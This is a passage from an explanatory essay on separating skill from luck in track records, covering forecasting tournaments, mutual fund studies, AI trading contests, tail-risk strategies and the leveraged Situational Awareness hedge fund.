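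The professionals' lead over the bots fell by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. That is about four times the standard error of the change, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The further one-point fall by the summer could easily be due to chance, and so could the bots' apparent decline during the first four tournaments. Metaculus notes that the bots could have been about 15 points behind the whole time.

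The choice of measure also matters, because counting wins ignores their margins. In spring 2026, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would have happened less than 1% of the time, so someone counting wins would have concluded that the professionals were better. But the bots often won by larger margins. An overconfident forecaster can beat a perfect one on most questions for the same reason, since the count leaves out how much each loses by.

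Individual rankings can be even less certain. The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete against each other, has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By MacKay's rule, if two entrants' yes-or-no forecasts typically differ by 0.1, their Brier scores over a season would need to differ by about 0.028 before we could rule out luck.

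### Deciding with a short record

People who favor judging by results can reply that an employer doesn't need to rule out luck. If she has to hire one of MacKay's two forecasters after 100 questions, she should hire the one with the better score, and that choice will be correct about 84% of the time. Waiting for 400 questions would raise that to 98%, but she may need a forecaster now. Results also accumulate quickly in some jobs. Someone who forecasts rain every day will have 400 results in just over a year, though they won't be independent, because wet days come in runs.

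Correcting for difficulty can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and we compare a perfect forecaster with one who always says 80%. If both answer the same questions, much of their luck cancels, and the expected gap between their scores reaches two standard deviations after about 340 questions, compared with about 4,400 each if they answer different ones. When forecasters can't all answer the same questions, a good difficulty adjustment can achieve part of that reduction by removing the luck shared by everyone on a question.

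The case for judging by prospects is strongest when someone makes only a few large decisions. Suppose one chief executive's acquisitions succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%. After ten acquisitions each, the better executive will have more successes only about 59% of the time, and the worse one will have more about a quarter of the time. Adjusting for risk can't make up for having ten results instead of four hundred. A board choosing between them should also read what each wrote before the deals, provided someone has shown that judging such reasoning helps predict who will do better.

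## Whether the best record belongs to the best judge

Comparing two people fairly takes many results, but most famous records are the best in a field of hundreds or thousands. In a field that large, the best record can be far better than its owner's skill would explain.

Suppose 1,000 fund managers guess, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. The chance that a particular manager beats it ten years running is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. If the managers have twenty-year careers and people can pick any ten years in a row, that chance rises to 99.7%. People notice the best of many records and forget the rest, which is a selection effect.

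Bayes' rule already accounts for this because it starts from how rare skill is. The mistake is to consider only how unlikely the record would be for someone guessing, as if we had picked this manager before the ten years began.

We can also compare the number of perfect records with the number guessing should produce, which is about one per 1,000 managers. If managers' results were independent, guessing would give five out of 1,000 a perfect record only about once in 300 times. So if we found five, some of them would probably be skilled, though we couldn't tell which.

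### The tournament paradox

The best contestant may have almost no chance of coming first, even when contestants differ greatly in skill. Aldous simulated a forecasting tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant had a fixed error, and these errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. On every question, contestants stated the true probability with their error randomly added or subtracted. The contestant with the lowest total Brier score won.

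In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate forecaster usually did better. A contestant with an error of 0.1 beat one with an error of 0.15 about 78% of the time, and a perfect forecaster beat someone with an error of 0.1 about 87% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament most often ranked near 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

This happens because the most accurate contestants make nearly identical forecasts and so get nearly identical scores, as if they were a single entrant. Contestants with errors of about 0.1 do slightly worse on average, but each errs in a different pattern. There are so many of them that someone's errors will happen to be in the direction of what occurred.

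Suppose every event has an even chance, as in MacKay's comparison of two forecasters. Someone whose forecasts are always off by 0.1 has about a 15% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions. If 20 such people enter, each erring in a random direction on every question, the chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. With 300 contestants of varying accuracy, Aldous expects the winner to score about 23 and a perfect forecaster to score 25, where lower is better.

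The same case shows why the winner's error tends to be near 0.1. An error of σ on every question makes the expected total 100σ² worse, while luck typically moves the total by 10σ. A contestant whose luck is two standard deviations better than average therefore beats the perfect forecaster by 20σ − 100σ², which is largest when σ is 0.1. With a smaller error, there is too little luck to win by. With a larger one, the cost of the errors outweighs the luck. (Contestants who care only about winning therefore have a reason to distort their forecasts.)

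The paradox depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. Aldous also ran tournaments in which the best contestant had an error of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, and everyone else's error rose by the same amount. The most accurate contestants soon became the most likely to win, because their forecasts now differed enough for some of them to get lucky too. Even then, the winner was often not one of the few best forecasters.

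Aldous doubts his assumption that contestants' errors are independent. Real contestants read the same news, so most will probably err in the same direction on a given question. If they all overestimated probabilities, for example, he thinks the best contestant would have a comparatively large chance of winning. So we can't use the simulation to estimate how often real tournaments pick the wrong person. But it still gives organizers a reason to select a group and test it again, as the Good Judgment Project did with its superforecasters, rather than trust whoever came first.

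### People who predicted the crash

Some forecasters are famous for a single correct call, such as predicting a crash that almost everyone else missed. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions. They are therefore overrepresented among the people who correctly predict an extreme event.

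Suppose the market crashes in 5% of years, and that 80 forecasters out of 100 are careful while the other 20 overreact.

| | Careful forecaster | Forecaster who overreacts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a crash before a crash year | 10% of the time | 40% of the time |
| Predicts a crash before an ordinary year | 1% of the time | 30% of the time |
| Is wrong | 5% of the time | 32% of the time |
| Chance of a crash after he or she predicts one | 34% | 7% |

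When a crash comes, 8 careful forecasters and 8 who overreact will have predicted it. Half of the forecasters who were right are therefore people who overreact, compared with 20% of all forecasters. An investor who follows these 16 afterwards will get many more false alarms per forecaster than if she followed the whole group.

Denrell and Fang found results consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments and in the economic forecasts that *The Wall Street Journal* collects from professionals. In the newspaper's data, the forecasters best at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. Their argument doesn't apply to someone who predicted a crash and rarely raised a false alarm, so a famous forecaster's other warnings are worth checking.

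Extremely good results can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of all managers are steady, with annual returns that average 10% with a standard deviation of 5%. The other half are erratic, with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%. A manager who returns 15% in a year is probably steady, and we should expect about 8.7% from her the next year. A manager who returns 40% is almost certainly erratic, because that return would be six standard deviations above a steady manager's average, so we should expect only 5% from him.

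Efron and Morris's adjustment would have kept these two managers in the same order, because it assumes that luck affects everyone's record equally. When some people's results are much more erratic than others', adjusting for luck can change who ranks first.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which success makes further success more likely, as it did for the company founders discussed earlier. In the model, people with nearly perfect records often had early luck that carried over into later results, and people a little below the top are more skilled on average. In the accompanying experiments, participants still tended to favor the top performers.

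### Scoring only the disasters

Journalists and courts often look at forecasts only after something terrible has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this can make the worst forecaster look best. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly due to chance. One forecaster always predicted the predictable part exactly. Another always gave the long-run average. A third, whom they call the extremist, added 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes to the best possible forecast.

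| Forecast | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist, who always aims too high, has by far the worst record overall but the best on the extreme cases. Chance pushed most of those outcomes well above what anyone could have predicted, so the extremist's forecasts came closest.

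In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists. Someone who had predicted an earthquake there every week would have looked like a better forecaster in 2009 than the scientists did.

Leaving out the ordinary cases causes the problem, and scoring them separately doesn't solve it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) finds that merely sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation, even if the forecasts are well calibrated. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting them by what the forecaster predicted instead. For example, a judge could check how often floods followed when a forecaster gave them at least a 50% chance.

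A judge who cares mainly about floods can also score each forecaster's flood probability every day, including dry days. Suppose floods come on 1% of days. On flood days, a forecaster who always says 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, while one who always says 1% scores 0.98. Over all days, the first forecaster scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.01.

### Are there more good funds than luck would produce?

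Thousands of mutual funds have published their returns for decades, so economists can check whether the best records are better than luck alone would produce. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, did this by simulating a world in which no fund has any alpha:

1. They estimated each US stock fund's alpha from its monthly returns between 1984 and 2006.
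2. They subtracted that alpha from the fund's returns. Its true alpha was then zero, but its risks and volatility stayed the same.
3. They drew months at random, with repeats, to create a new history. All funds got the same months, so that events affecting many funds at once still did so.
4. They estimated every fund's alpha again and divided it by its standard error, which stops small, volatile funds from dominating the top of the list.
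5. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the simulated rankings with the real one.

If the real top funds do better than the simulated top funds, some of them probably have skill. After fees, real funds at most ranks did worse than simulated funds at the same ranks, and only the very best did about as well as luck would predict. When Fama and French added the funds' expenses back, they found evidence of skill at the top and of harmful trading at the bottom.

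If a fund has zero alpha after fees, its manager is skilled enough to earn those fees back. Fama and French therefore concluded that few managers had enough skill to cover their costs, which is a weaker claim than saying that no manager had any skill.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, used funds' p-values to estimate how many funds belong to each group. A fund's p-value is the chance that it would show an alpha at least as far from zero as its measured one if its true alpha were zero. For funds whose true alpha is zero, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Skilled funds mostly have low p-values. Suppose that 300 funds out of 1,000 have p-values above 0.6. If nearly all of these are zero-alpha funds, they make up about 40% of the zero-alpha group, so that group contains about 750 funds. At the usual 5% level, about 19 of those 750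 will have significantly positive alphas by luck. If the real data contain 20 funds with significantly positive alphas, perhaps one of them is skilled.

By this method, about 75% of the 2,076 funds studied had zero alpha after expenses, 24% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha by 2006. The share with positive alpha had been about 14% in 1990.

Later critics argued that both methods miss real skill. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) simulated funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year, which is large for a fund, and found that the method of Barras and colleagues counted 65% of them as zero-alpha. For a rough calculation of how this happens, suppose a fund has a true alpha of 2% a year, a ten-year record, and a standard deviation of 6% in the part of its annual returns that the market doesn't explain. It has about a 24% chance of a p-value above 0.6, compared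 with 40% for a fund with no alpha. The method would therefore count about 60% of such funds (24/40) as having no alpha. Barras and colleagues replied that the critics had chosen unfavorable assumptions and that the bias is smaller in realistic data.

Harvey and Liu (2022) found a different fault in Fama and French's simulation. When a fund has a short history, a random draw of months can include very few in which the fund existed. Its simulated alpha is then very unreliable, and a few such funds can set an unfairly high standard for the real ones. So there is strong evidence that the average fund doesn't earn back its fees, but much weaker evidence that almost no manager can.

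S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly counts how many funds in the best quarter of their category stay there. By luck alone, 6.25% would stay for two more years and 0.4% for four. S&P's counts have often been close to these figures or below them. Counts can fall below chance without skill being harmful, because a boom in technology stocks can put many technology-heavy funds at the top and a slump can then remove them all together. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) found that fees and recent price rises in the stocks that funds held explained most of the persistence in returns, and that the rest was mainly among the worst funds.

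### Skill that investors don't receive

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, think that economists have been wrong to measure a fund manager's skill by her alpha after fees. When a manager does well, investors send her more money. She has to put it into her second-best ideas, and her larger trades move prices against her. Investors keep adding money until her fund is no better for them than an index fund, at which point her alpha after fees is zero, however skilled she is.

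They therefore measure value added, which is the fund's alpha before fees multiplied by its size. Suppose Grace earns an alpha of 5% a year on 100 million dollars and Henry earns 1% on 5 billion. Grace has the higher alpha, but she takes only 5 million dollars a year out of the market, while Henry takes 50 million. If Henry charges a 1% fee, he keeps the whole 50 million, and his clients do no better than they would in an index fund.

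The average fund added about $3.2 million a year by this measure, and differences between funds lasted as long as ten years. More than half of the funds had negative value added, but the other funds' larger gains outweighed those losses.

Fund size also depends on past luck, so one year's value added can be a misleading measure of skill. If a lucky fund grows to 5 billion dollars and then gets another lucky 1%, its manager will look as good as Henry. The ten-year persistence therefore matters more than the average. Persistent value added is good evidence that some managers are skilled, but investors gain nothing from the value that managers keep as fees.

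### The strategies nobody shows

Fund managers publish their poor years, but a researcher who designs trading strategies can test hundreds of them on past prices and show clients only the best. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a version of the Sharpe ratio that corrects for the number of strategies tried.

First, they estimate how good the best strategy would look if all N strategies were worthless:

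expected best ≈ s × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried, and z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area under the curve to its left. The next step is to calculate the chance that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals this expected best would do at least as well as the one the researcher found. The deflated Sharpe ratio is 1 minus that chance, and researchers usually want it to be at least 0.95.

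Suppose the researcher's best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. The measured annual Sharpe ratios of worthless strategies over the same period have a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45.

| Strategies tried | Expected best if all are worthless | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

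The same returns are almost conclusive if she tried one strategy and close to worthless as evidence if she tried a thousand. (The table assumes that returns follow a bell curve. The full formula also adjusts for lopsided returns and for extreme gains and losses.)

The correction works only if the researcher reports how many strategies she tried. A hundred small variations on one idea should count as far fewer than a hundred strategies, but there is no exact rule for the number. Even an honest count leaves out what other people tried on the same prices before her. Testing the strategy on new data avoids most of these problems, because nobody could have chosen the strategy to fit those data.

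### AI trading contests

Contests between AI trading systems have all of these problems, and they usually cover a much shorter period. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts in a 17-day contest called Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and OpenAI's GPT-5 with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. By the formula for funds, a trader would need a true yearly Sharpe ratio above 9 to have an expected t-statistic of 2 after 17 days.

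In a second round, which started that November, eight models traded US technology stocks in four separate contests. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.6% in a contest where the models could see how their rivals were doing. Its return over all four contests was 12.1%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Qwen3 Max, which won the first round, seems to have lost heavily. The website Aigazine put its account at $5,953 soon after the second round, though that figure is not confirmed elsewhere.

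ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests. Each had at least one model that made money, but the median model made money in only two. A reader who hears only about the winners will think that AI systems trade much better than they do.

In a longer test, researchers at Tsinghua University and the AI company Stepfun had ten language models trade large Chinese stocks using past prices from January 2024 to April 2026 (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *From Knowing to Doing*). They disguised the stocks' names and the dates because a model might remember what happened. One model bought a stock as a "defensive blue-chip" when it could see the names, but declined to trade in all 25 trials when it was shown the same numbers without them.

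The ten models' returns ranged from -24.2% to 85.3%, while the market index gained 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues split each return into the parts that came from the market, from styles such as buying stocks that had recently risen, and from picking particular stocks.

| Model | Median total return | From the market | From style | From stock picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8% | 29.2% | −0.7% |
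| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 11.8% | −14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0% | 16.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 38.3% | 23.6% | −38.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1% | 22.0% | −77.8% |

(The last three columns are averages over several runs, so they don't add up to the medians.)

Nine of the ten models lost money by picking stocks, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, roughly broke even but came fourth by total return. GPT-5.5 came second by total return but sixth by stock picking. The winner, Qwen3.6-Plus, did well mainly because its investment style made money and its stock picking lost little. Of 18 conventional statistical models trained on older prices, 14 also beat the index, and the best gained 86.6%. This suggests that the period favored a range of simple strategies.

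Qwen's information ratio, which is a Sharpe ratio measured against the index instead of a safe asset, was 0.48. Over about 2.2 years, that gives a t-statistic of 0.7. At the same ratio, reaching 2 would take about 17 years. If ten models had no advantage over the index and their results were independent, the best of them would have an expected information ratio of about 1.07. The expected figure is probably lower here because the models shared many of the same bets, but Qwen's lead over the index wouldn't be significant even if it had been the only model tested.

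The evidence that some models are bad traders is stronger. The four models with the lowest returns traded far more than the top five. One of them, GLM-5.1, bought and sold stock worth about 100 times its portfolio each year, which would cost around 10% of the portfolio in trading fees alone. Heavy trading is a habit, so it is more likely to recur than a lucky pick.

Qwen models came first in Alpha Arena's opening round, in this test, and in a live currency-trading contest at the University of Hong Kong, where the winner gained 9.9%. These three results don't show that Qwen's developer, Alibaba, has built an exceptional trader, because the first two winners were different versions of Qwen and the list leaves out Alpha Arena's second round.

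A model's result can also change from one run to the next. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six small and mid-size models 91 times on US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A contest that runs each model once, as *AStockArena* (2026) did with ten Chinese stocks, can't separate differences between models from differences between runs.

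None of Wang's 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Wang also compared each purchase and sale with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. A model with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random choices on average, and the real models ranked at the 54th. Seven runs finished above the 95th percentile, where four or five would be expected by chance, and someone shown only those seven would have seen what looked like talented traders. But six runs finished below the 5th percentile, so the runs varied more than expected by chance but did not tend towards success.

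The models' returns didn't change measurably when Wang removed the news headlines about the companies, or gave two of the models headlines about the wrong companies.

Stronger models may do better, but early evidence is not encouraging. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models develop strategies on Chinese stock prices from 2022 and 2023. Each model had to commit to one strategy before the researchers tested it on 2024 prices, so it could not try many strategies on the test year and keep the best. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every stock in equal amounts.

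Public contests could also understate what AI can do. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. But he expects that anyone who builds a bot with such an edge will keep quiet, because trading with it will earn more than publicizing it. If he is right, the best records will be missing from the contests.

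## Good records that hide rare, large losses

More months of trading would settle most questions about the AI contests. But some strategies lose money so rarely that even a long record will probably look good.

Suppose a strategy gains 2% in 95% of years and loses 60% in the other 5%. Its average return is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 60 = −1.1% a year. But about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of the people who use it for ten years will gain every year, and their records will look like those of a savings account. Recovering from a 60% loss would take about 46 years of 2% gains.

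A small chance of a very large loss is called tail risk, and clean years are weak evidence against it. Suppose an investor thinks a fund is equally likely to be using this dangerous strategy or a safe one that gains 2% every year. Each clean year multiplies the odds of the dangerous strategy by 0.95. After ten clean years she should still put its chance at 37%, and she would need 58 clean years to lower that to 5%.

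Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculates how long it takes to estimate such a risk from experience. If a disaster has probability p each year, estimating p from how often it happens in T years gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/T). For a 5% risk, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² = 475 years. Even then, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 7%. The strategy above makes money on average if the chance of disaster is below 3.2%, so after 475 years an investor might still not know whether to use it.

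Watching 475 funds for one year is no substitute, because a crisis tends to hit many of them at once. Failed funds are also often missing from the data, since few hedge-fund databases, Lo notes, keep the histories of funds that have closed. If 1,000 funds used the 2% strategy and each closed after its first disaster, a database of survivors would contain about 600 perfect records after ten years.

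Lo also criticizes Value at Risk, a common measure of how much a portfolio could lose. It is often set at the loss the portfolio is expected to exceed only 5% of the time. If the chance of the 60% loss were 4% instead of 5%, Value at Risk would show no loss.

### Selling insurance against a crash

Lo's best-known example is an imaginary hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners. According to Econbrowser, its strategy was to sell put options on the S&P 500 index. A put option works like insurance. The buyer pays a premium, and the seller pays out if the index falls below an agreed level by a certain date.

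Econbrowser gives an example from when the index stood at about 1,250. A put that paid $100 for every point below 1,150 cost about $750. The seller keeps the whole premium unless the index falls by more than 8%. If it falls by 20%, to 1,000, she has to pay 150 × $100 = $15,000, or twenty times the premium. If she had set aside $15,000 for each put, she would earn 5% on it every time the index stayed above 1,150 and lose nearly all of it in a 20% fall.

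Lo calculated what his fund would have earned from 1992 to 1999 by selling puts about 7% below the index. The fund would have averaged 3.7% a month, against 1.4% for the index, and lost money in only 6 of 96 months. Its annual Sharpe ratio would have been 1.94, about twice the index's. Selling puts takes no skill, and those eight years happened not to include a crash like that of October 1987, when the index fell 20% in a day.

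Insurance buyers may pay more than the expected loss because they want the protection, and the seller then earns a fair reward for carrying their risk. But an investor can't tell from eight good years whether the premiums were high enough.

The fund's holdings might not reveal the danger either. In a second example, Lo's fund sells no options but produces nearly the same gains and losses by trading the underlying stock, buying more as the price falls and selling as it rises. A client who looked at its accounts would find only shares and cash, and would have to know what the manager planned to do next to see the risk.

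### Imitating a skilled manager

Selling puts produces one kind of impressive record. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that a manager with no skill can imitate almost any record if he accepts some chance of a disastrous loss.

Suppose Irene has the skill to beat safe assets by 10% every year. Jack has no skill, but each year he can make a bet that has a 1/1.1, or 91%, chance of multiplying his clients' money by 1.1, relative to safe assets, and otherwise loses all of it. The bet is fair because (1/1.1) × 1.1 = 1, so before fees his clients' expected return is the same as that of safe assets. Yet Jack has a 1/1.1¹⁰, or 39%, chance of matching Irene's record for ten years.

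Someone making fair bets can multiply his money by M with a probability of 1/M. A higher probability would raise his average result above what fair bets can produce.

This limits what we can learn from returns. A manager like Irene is only 2.6 times as likely as one like Jack to produce a ten-year record like hers. If one manager in 20 is like Irene and the rest are like Jack, such a record raises the chance that a manager is skilled from 5% to 12%. It would be much stronger evidence if the unskilled managers were picking stocks at random, since few of them would then have smooth records. Jack needn't be dishonest. He may sincerely believe that the disaster he is betting against can't happen.

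Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones based on returns alone. Delaying bonuses or taking them back after losses doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

### A score that is harder to manipulate

The Sharpe ratio is especially easy to manipulate because unusually large gains count as risk. Suppose a fund's excess return is equally likely to be −5%, 5%, 10% or 50%. Its average is 15%, its standard deviation is 20.9% and its Sharpe ratio is 0.72. If the manager threw away part of the largest gain, so that it was 20% instead of 50%, the average would fall to 7.5%, but the Sharpe ratio would rise to 0.83. Her clients would earn less in the best case and no more in the others. In practice she would sell the right to that part of the gain for a small steady income, which would raise the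 ratio further.

*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2007) describes this and other ways of raising the ratio. For example, a manager who has been lucky early can cut risk so that later results hardly dilute the good average, while one who has been unlucky can increase risk so that the bad start counts for less.

They propose a score that a manager without any special knowledge can't expect to improve by such tricks. For yearly returns and a moderately cautious investor, it is

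score = −½ × ln(average of [(1 + safe return)/(1 + fund return)]²).

If the fund earns the same return every year, the score is roughly that return minus the return on safe assets. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, the score always rises when a return rises. If safe assets pay nothing, throwing away the large gain in the last example lowers the score from 9.8% to 6.2%. Large losses also lower the score sharply. Over twenty years that include one 60% loss, the 2% strategy returns an average of −1.1% a year but scores −10.2%.

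The score still can't reveal a loss that hasn't happened. Ten years of the 2% strategy without a large loss score about 2%, the same as ten years of a safe 2% return. The score protects against such strategies on average, because the very low scores of users who suffer the loss outweigh the inflated scores of the others, but it doesn't protect an investor who is looking at one clean record.

Foster and Young accept that some performance measures cannot be manipulated, even though every pay scheme can. This is probably because a score can fall without limit, as the log score does when a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens. A manager who loses everything gets a score of minus infinity, but nobody can make him pay back more money than he has.

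### The Situational Awareness fund

Borrowing can also create risk that a good record hides, whether the gains are huge or steady. A clear recent example is a hedge fund that gained 439% in six months and then nearly collapsed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It predicted very fast progress in AI and enormous spending on the chips, data centers and power that AI would need. He then started a fund of the same name without any trading experience, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

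The fund's bets followed from the essay. Fortune (2026) found that the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that it also owned CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The fund bet against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit. The Free Press' *How to lose 35 billion* attributes these bets to Aschenbrenner's view that AI would soon make much of the companies' software obsolete.

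He also borrowed to make these bets larger, though reports differ on how much. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the fund borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of its own. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *牛来了又走了，AI股神暴亏300亿内幕曝光* (2026), says the fund held more than 45 billion dollars at its peak and nearly 100 billion with borrowed money, which implies it borrowed about 1.20 dollars for every dollar of its own.

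| Period in 2026 | Return |
|---|---|
| January to May | about 270% |
| January to June | 439% |
| July | −67% |
| July to September | −65% |
| January to September | 88.5% |

On July 24, Aschenbrenner told investors about the 439% gain and suggested it was a good time to add money. AI stocks were already falling. As the fund's losses grew, its banks demanded more collateral. The fund sold shares to meet these margin calls, and the sales pushed prices down further. Roytburg reports that rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and were betting that it would have to sell. Before the market opened on July 30, the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public stocks at more than 10% below the market price.

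The fund survived with about $10 billion, including a large stake in the AI company Anthropic. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, points out that banks wouldn't lend against shares in a private company like Anthropic, so they couldn't force the fund to sell its stake.

An investor who put in 100 dollars in January had 539 dollars at the end of June and about 189 dollars at the end of September (539 × 0.35 ≈ 189), which is consistent with the headline return of 88.5%. But an investor who put in 100 dollars on July 1 had only 35 dollars left at the end of September. The headline return describes the first investor's result and doesn't show how many clients were in the second investor's position.

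No return for October or November has been published, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* notes that the September figure leaves out another sell-off in October. By the end of September, the fund had bought AI stocks again, including more than $440 million of shares in the cloud company SharonAI, which fell by 58% in October. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, nobody outside the fund knows whether it still held the shares. If it did, it lost about $255 million on them, which is only around 2.5% of a $10 billion fund.

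### What the 439% gain was evidence of

Brown, a former head of research at the investment firm AQR, argues that the 439% gain should have worried investors. His column appeared on August 3, after the collapse, so he may have chosen the subject with hindsight. But he bases his argument only on the figure that investors received on July 24, and any of them could have done the calculation that day.

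It starts from the Kelly fraction, the bet size for the fastest long-run growth, which John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out in 1956. For an investment portfolio, suppose the average yearly return above cash is μ and its standard deviation is σ. With leverage L, long-run growth above cash is approximately

growth = Lμ − L²σ²/2.

The first term is the extra return from borrowing. The second is the growth lost to volatility, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. For example, a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss turns $100 into $75. Doubling the leverage doubles the first term but quadruples the second. Growth is therefore highest when L = μ/σ², falls to zero at twice that leverage, and is negative beyond it.

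Brown generously supposes that a portfolio of AI stocks had a 40% edge over cash, with 50% volatility. The leverage that maximizes growth is then 0.4/0.5² = 1.6, and growth is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 a year, or a typical gain of 17% over half a year. If returns follow the usual bell-curve model, a fund with this leverage has about a 0.4% chance of gaining at least 439% in half a year, so we should expect such a gain less than once a century.

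We can repeat the calculation for other amounts of leverage. Reports of the fund's own leverage range from about 2.2 to 4 or more.

| Leverage | Median half-year | Average half-year | Chance of gaining 439% or more | Chance of losing half or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no borrowing) | 15% | 22% | under 0.001% | 1% |
| 1.6 (Kelly) | 17% | 38% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 2.2 | 15% | 55% | 2% | 14% |
| 3.2 (twice Kelly) | 0% | 90% | 7% | 27% |
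| 4 | −18% | 123% | 9% | 36% |

A 439% gain is about 26 times as likely at a leverage of 4 as at 1.6, even though the typical investor at a leverage of 4 loses money. If we had thought that one such fund in ten used a leverage of 4 and the rest used 1.6, then after seeing the gain we should put the chance of the higher leverage at about 74%. The gain is therefore strong evidence of overbetting, if Brown's figures for edge and volatility are roughly right.

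A few enormous winners raise the averages in the table, which hides the danger. After five years at a leverage of 4, the average outcome in this model is almost 3,000 times the original stake, but the median investor has lost 86% of their stake.

Brown slightly overstates the risk when he writes that anyone who bets twice the Kelly amount or more is guaranteed to lose everything. Betting exactly twice the Kelly amount gives the same long-run growth as holding cash. The fund tends to shrink towards nothing relative to cash only when bets are larger than that.

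The calculation also assumes that the fund keeps its leverage constant, borrows at the cash rate and can trade without moving prices, none of which was true in July. It ignores fees, which would make the gain harder to achieve, and it treats the fund as a single portfolio of stocks, although some of its gains probably came from private stakes.

The assumed size of the edge matters most. If AI stocks really had a 100% edge over cash, the best leverage would be 4, and the chance of a 439% half-year would be about 31%. But with that edge, the stocks would double every year on average without any borrowing, and edges that large are far rarer than lucky half-years with too much leverage. The gain could still be evidence of such an edge, since the return alone isn't enough to rule one out.

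The fund's July loss suggests that its leverage was closer to 2.2 than to 4. Roytburg reports that memory-chip and other AI stocks fell by about 30%. At a leverage of 2.2, a 30% fall would have lost the fund 66%, and it lost 67%. At a leverage of 4, a 25% fall would have wiped it out. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the fund's private stakes, its bets against software and the discount it gave Citadel, but a leverage of 4 across the whole fund still seems unlikely.

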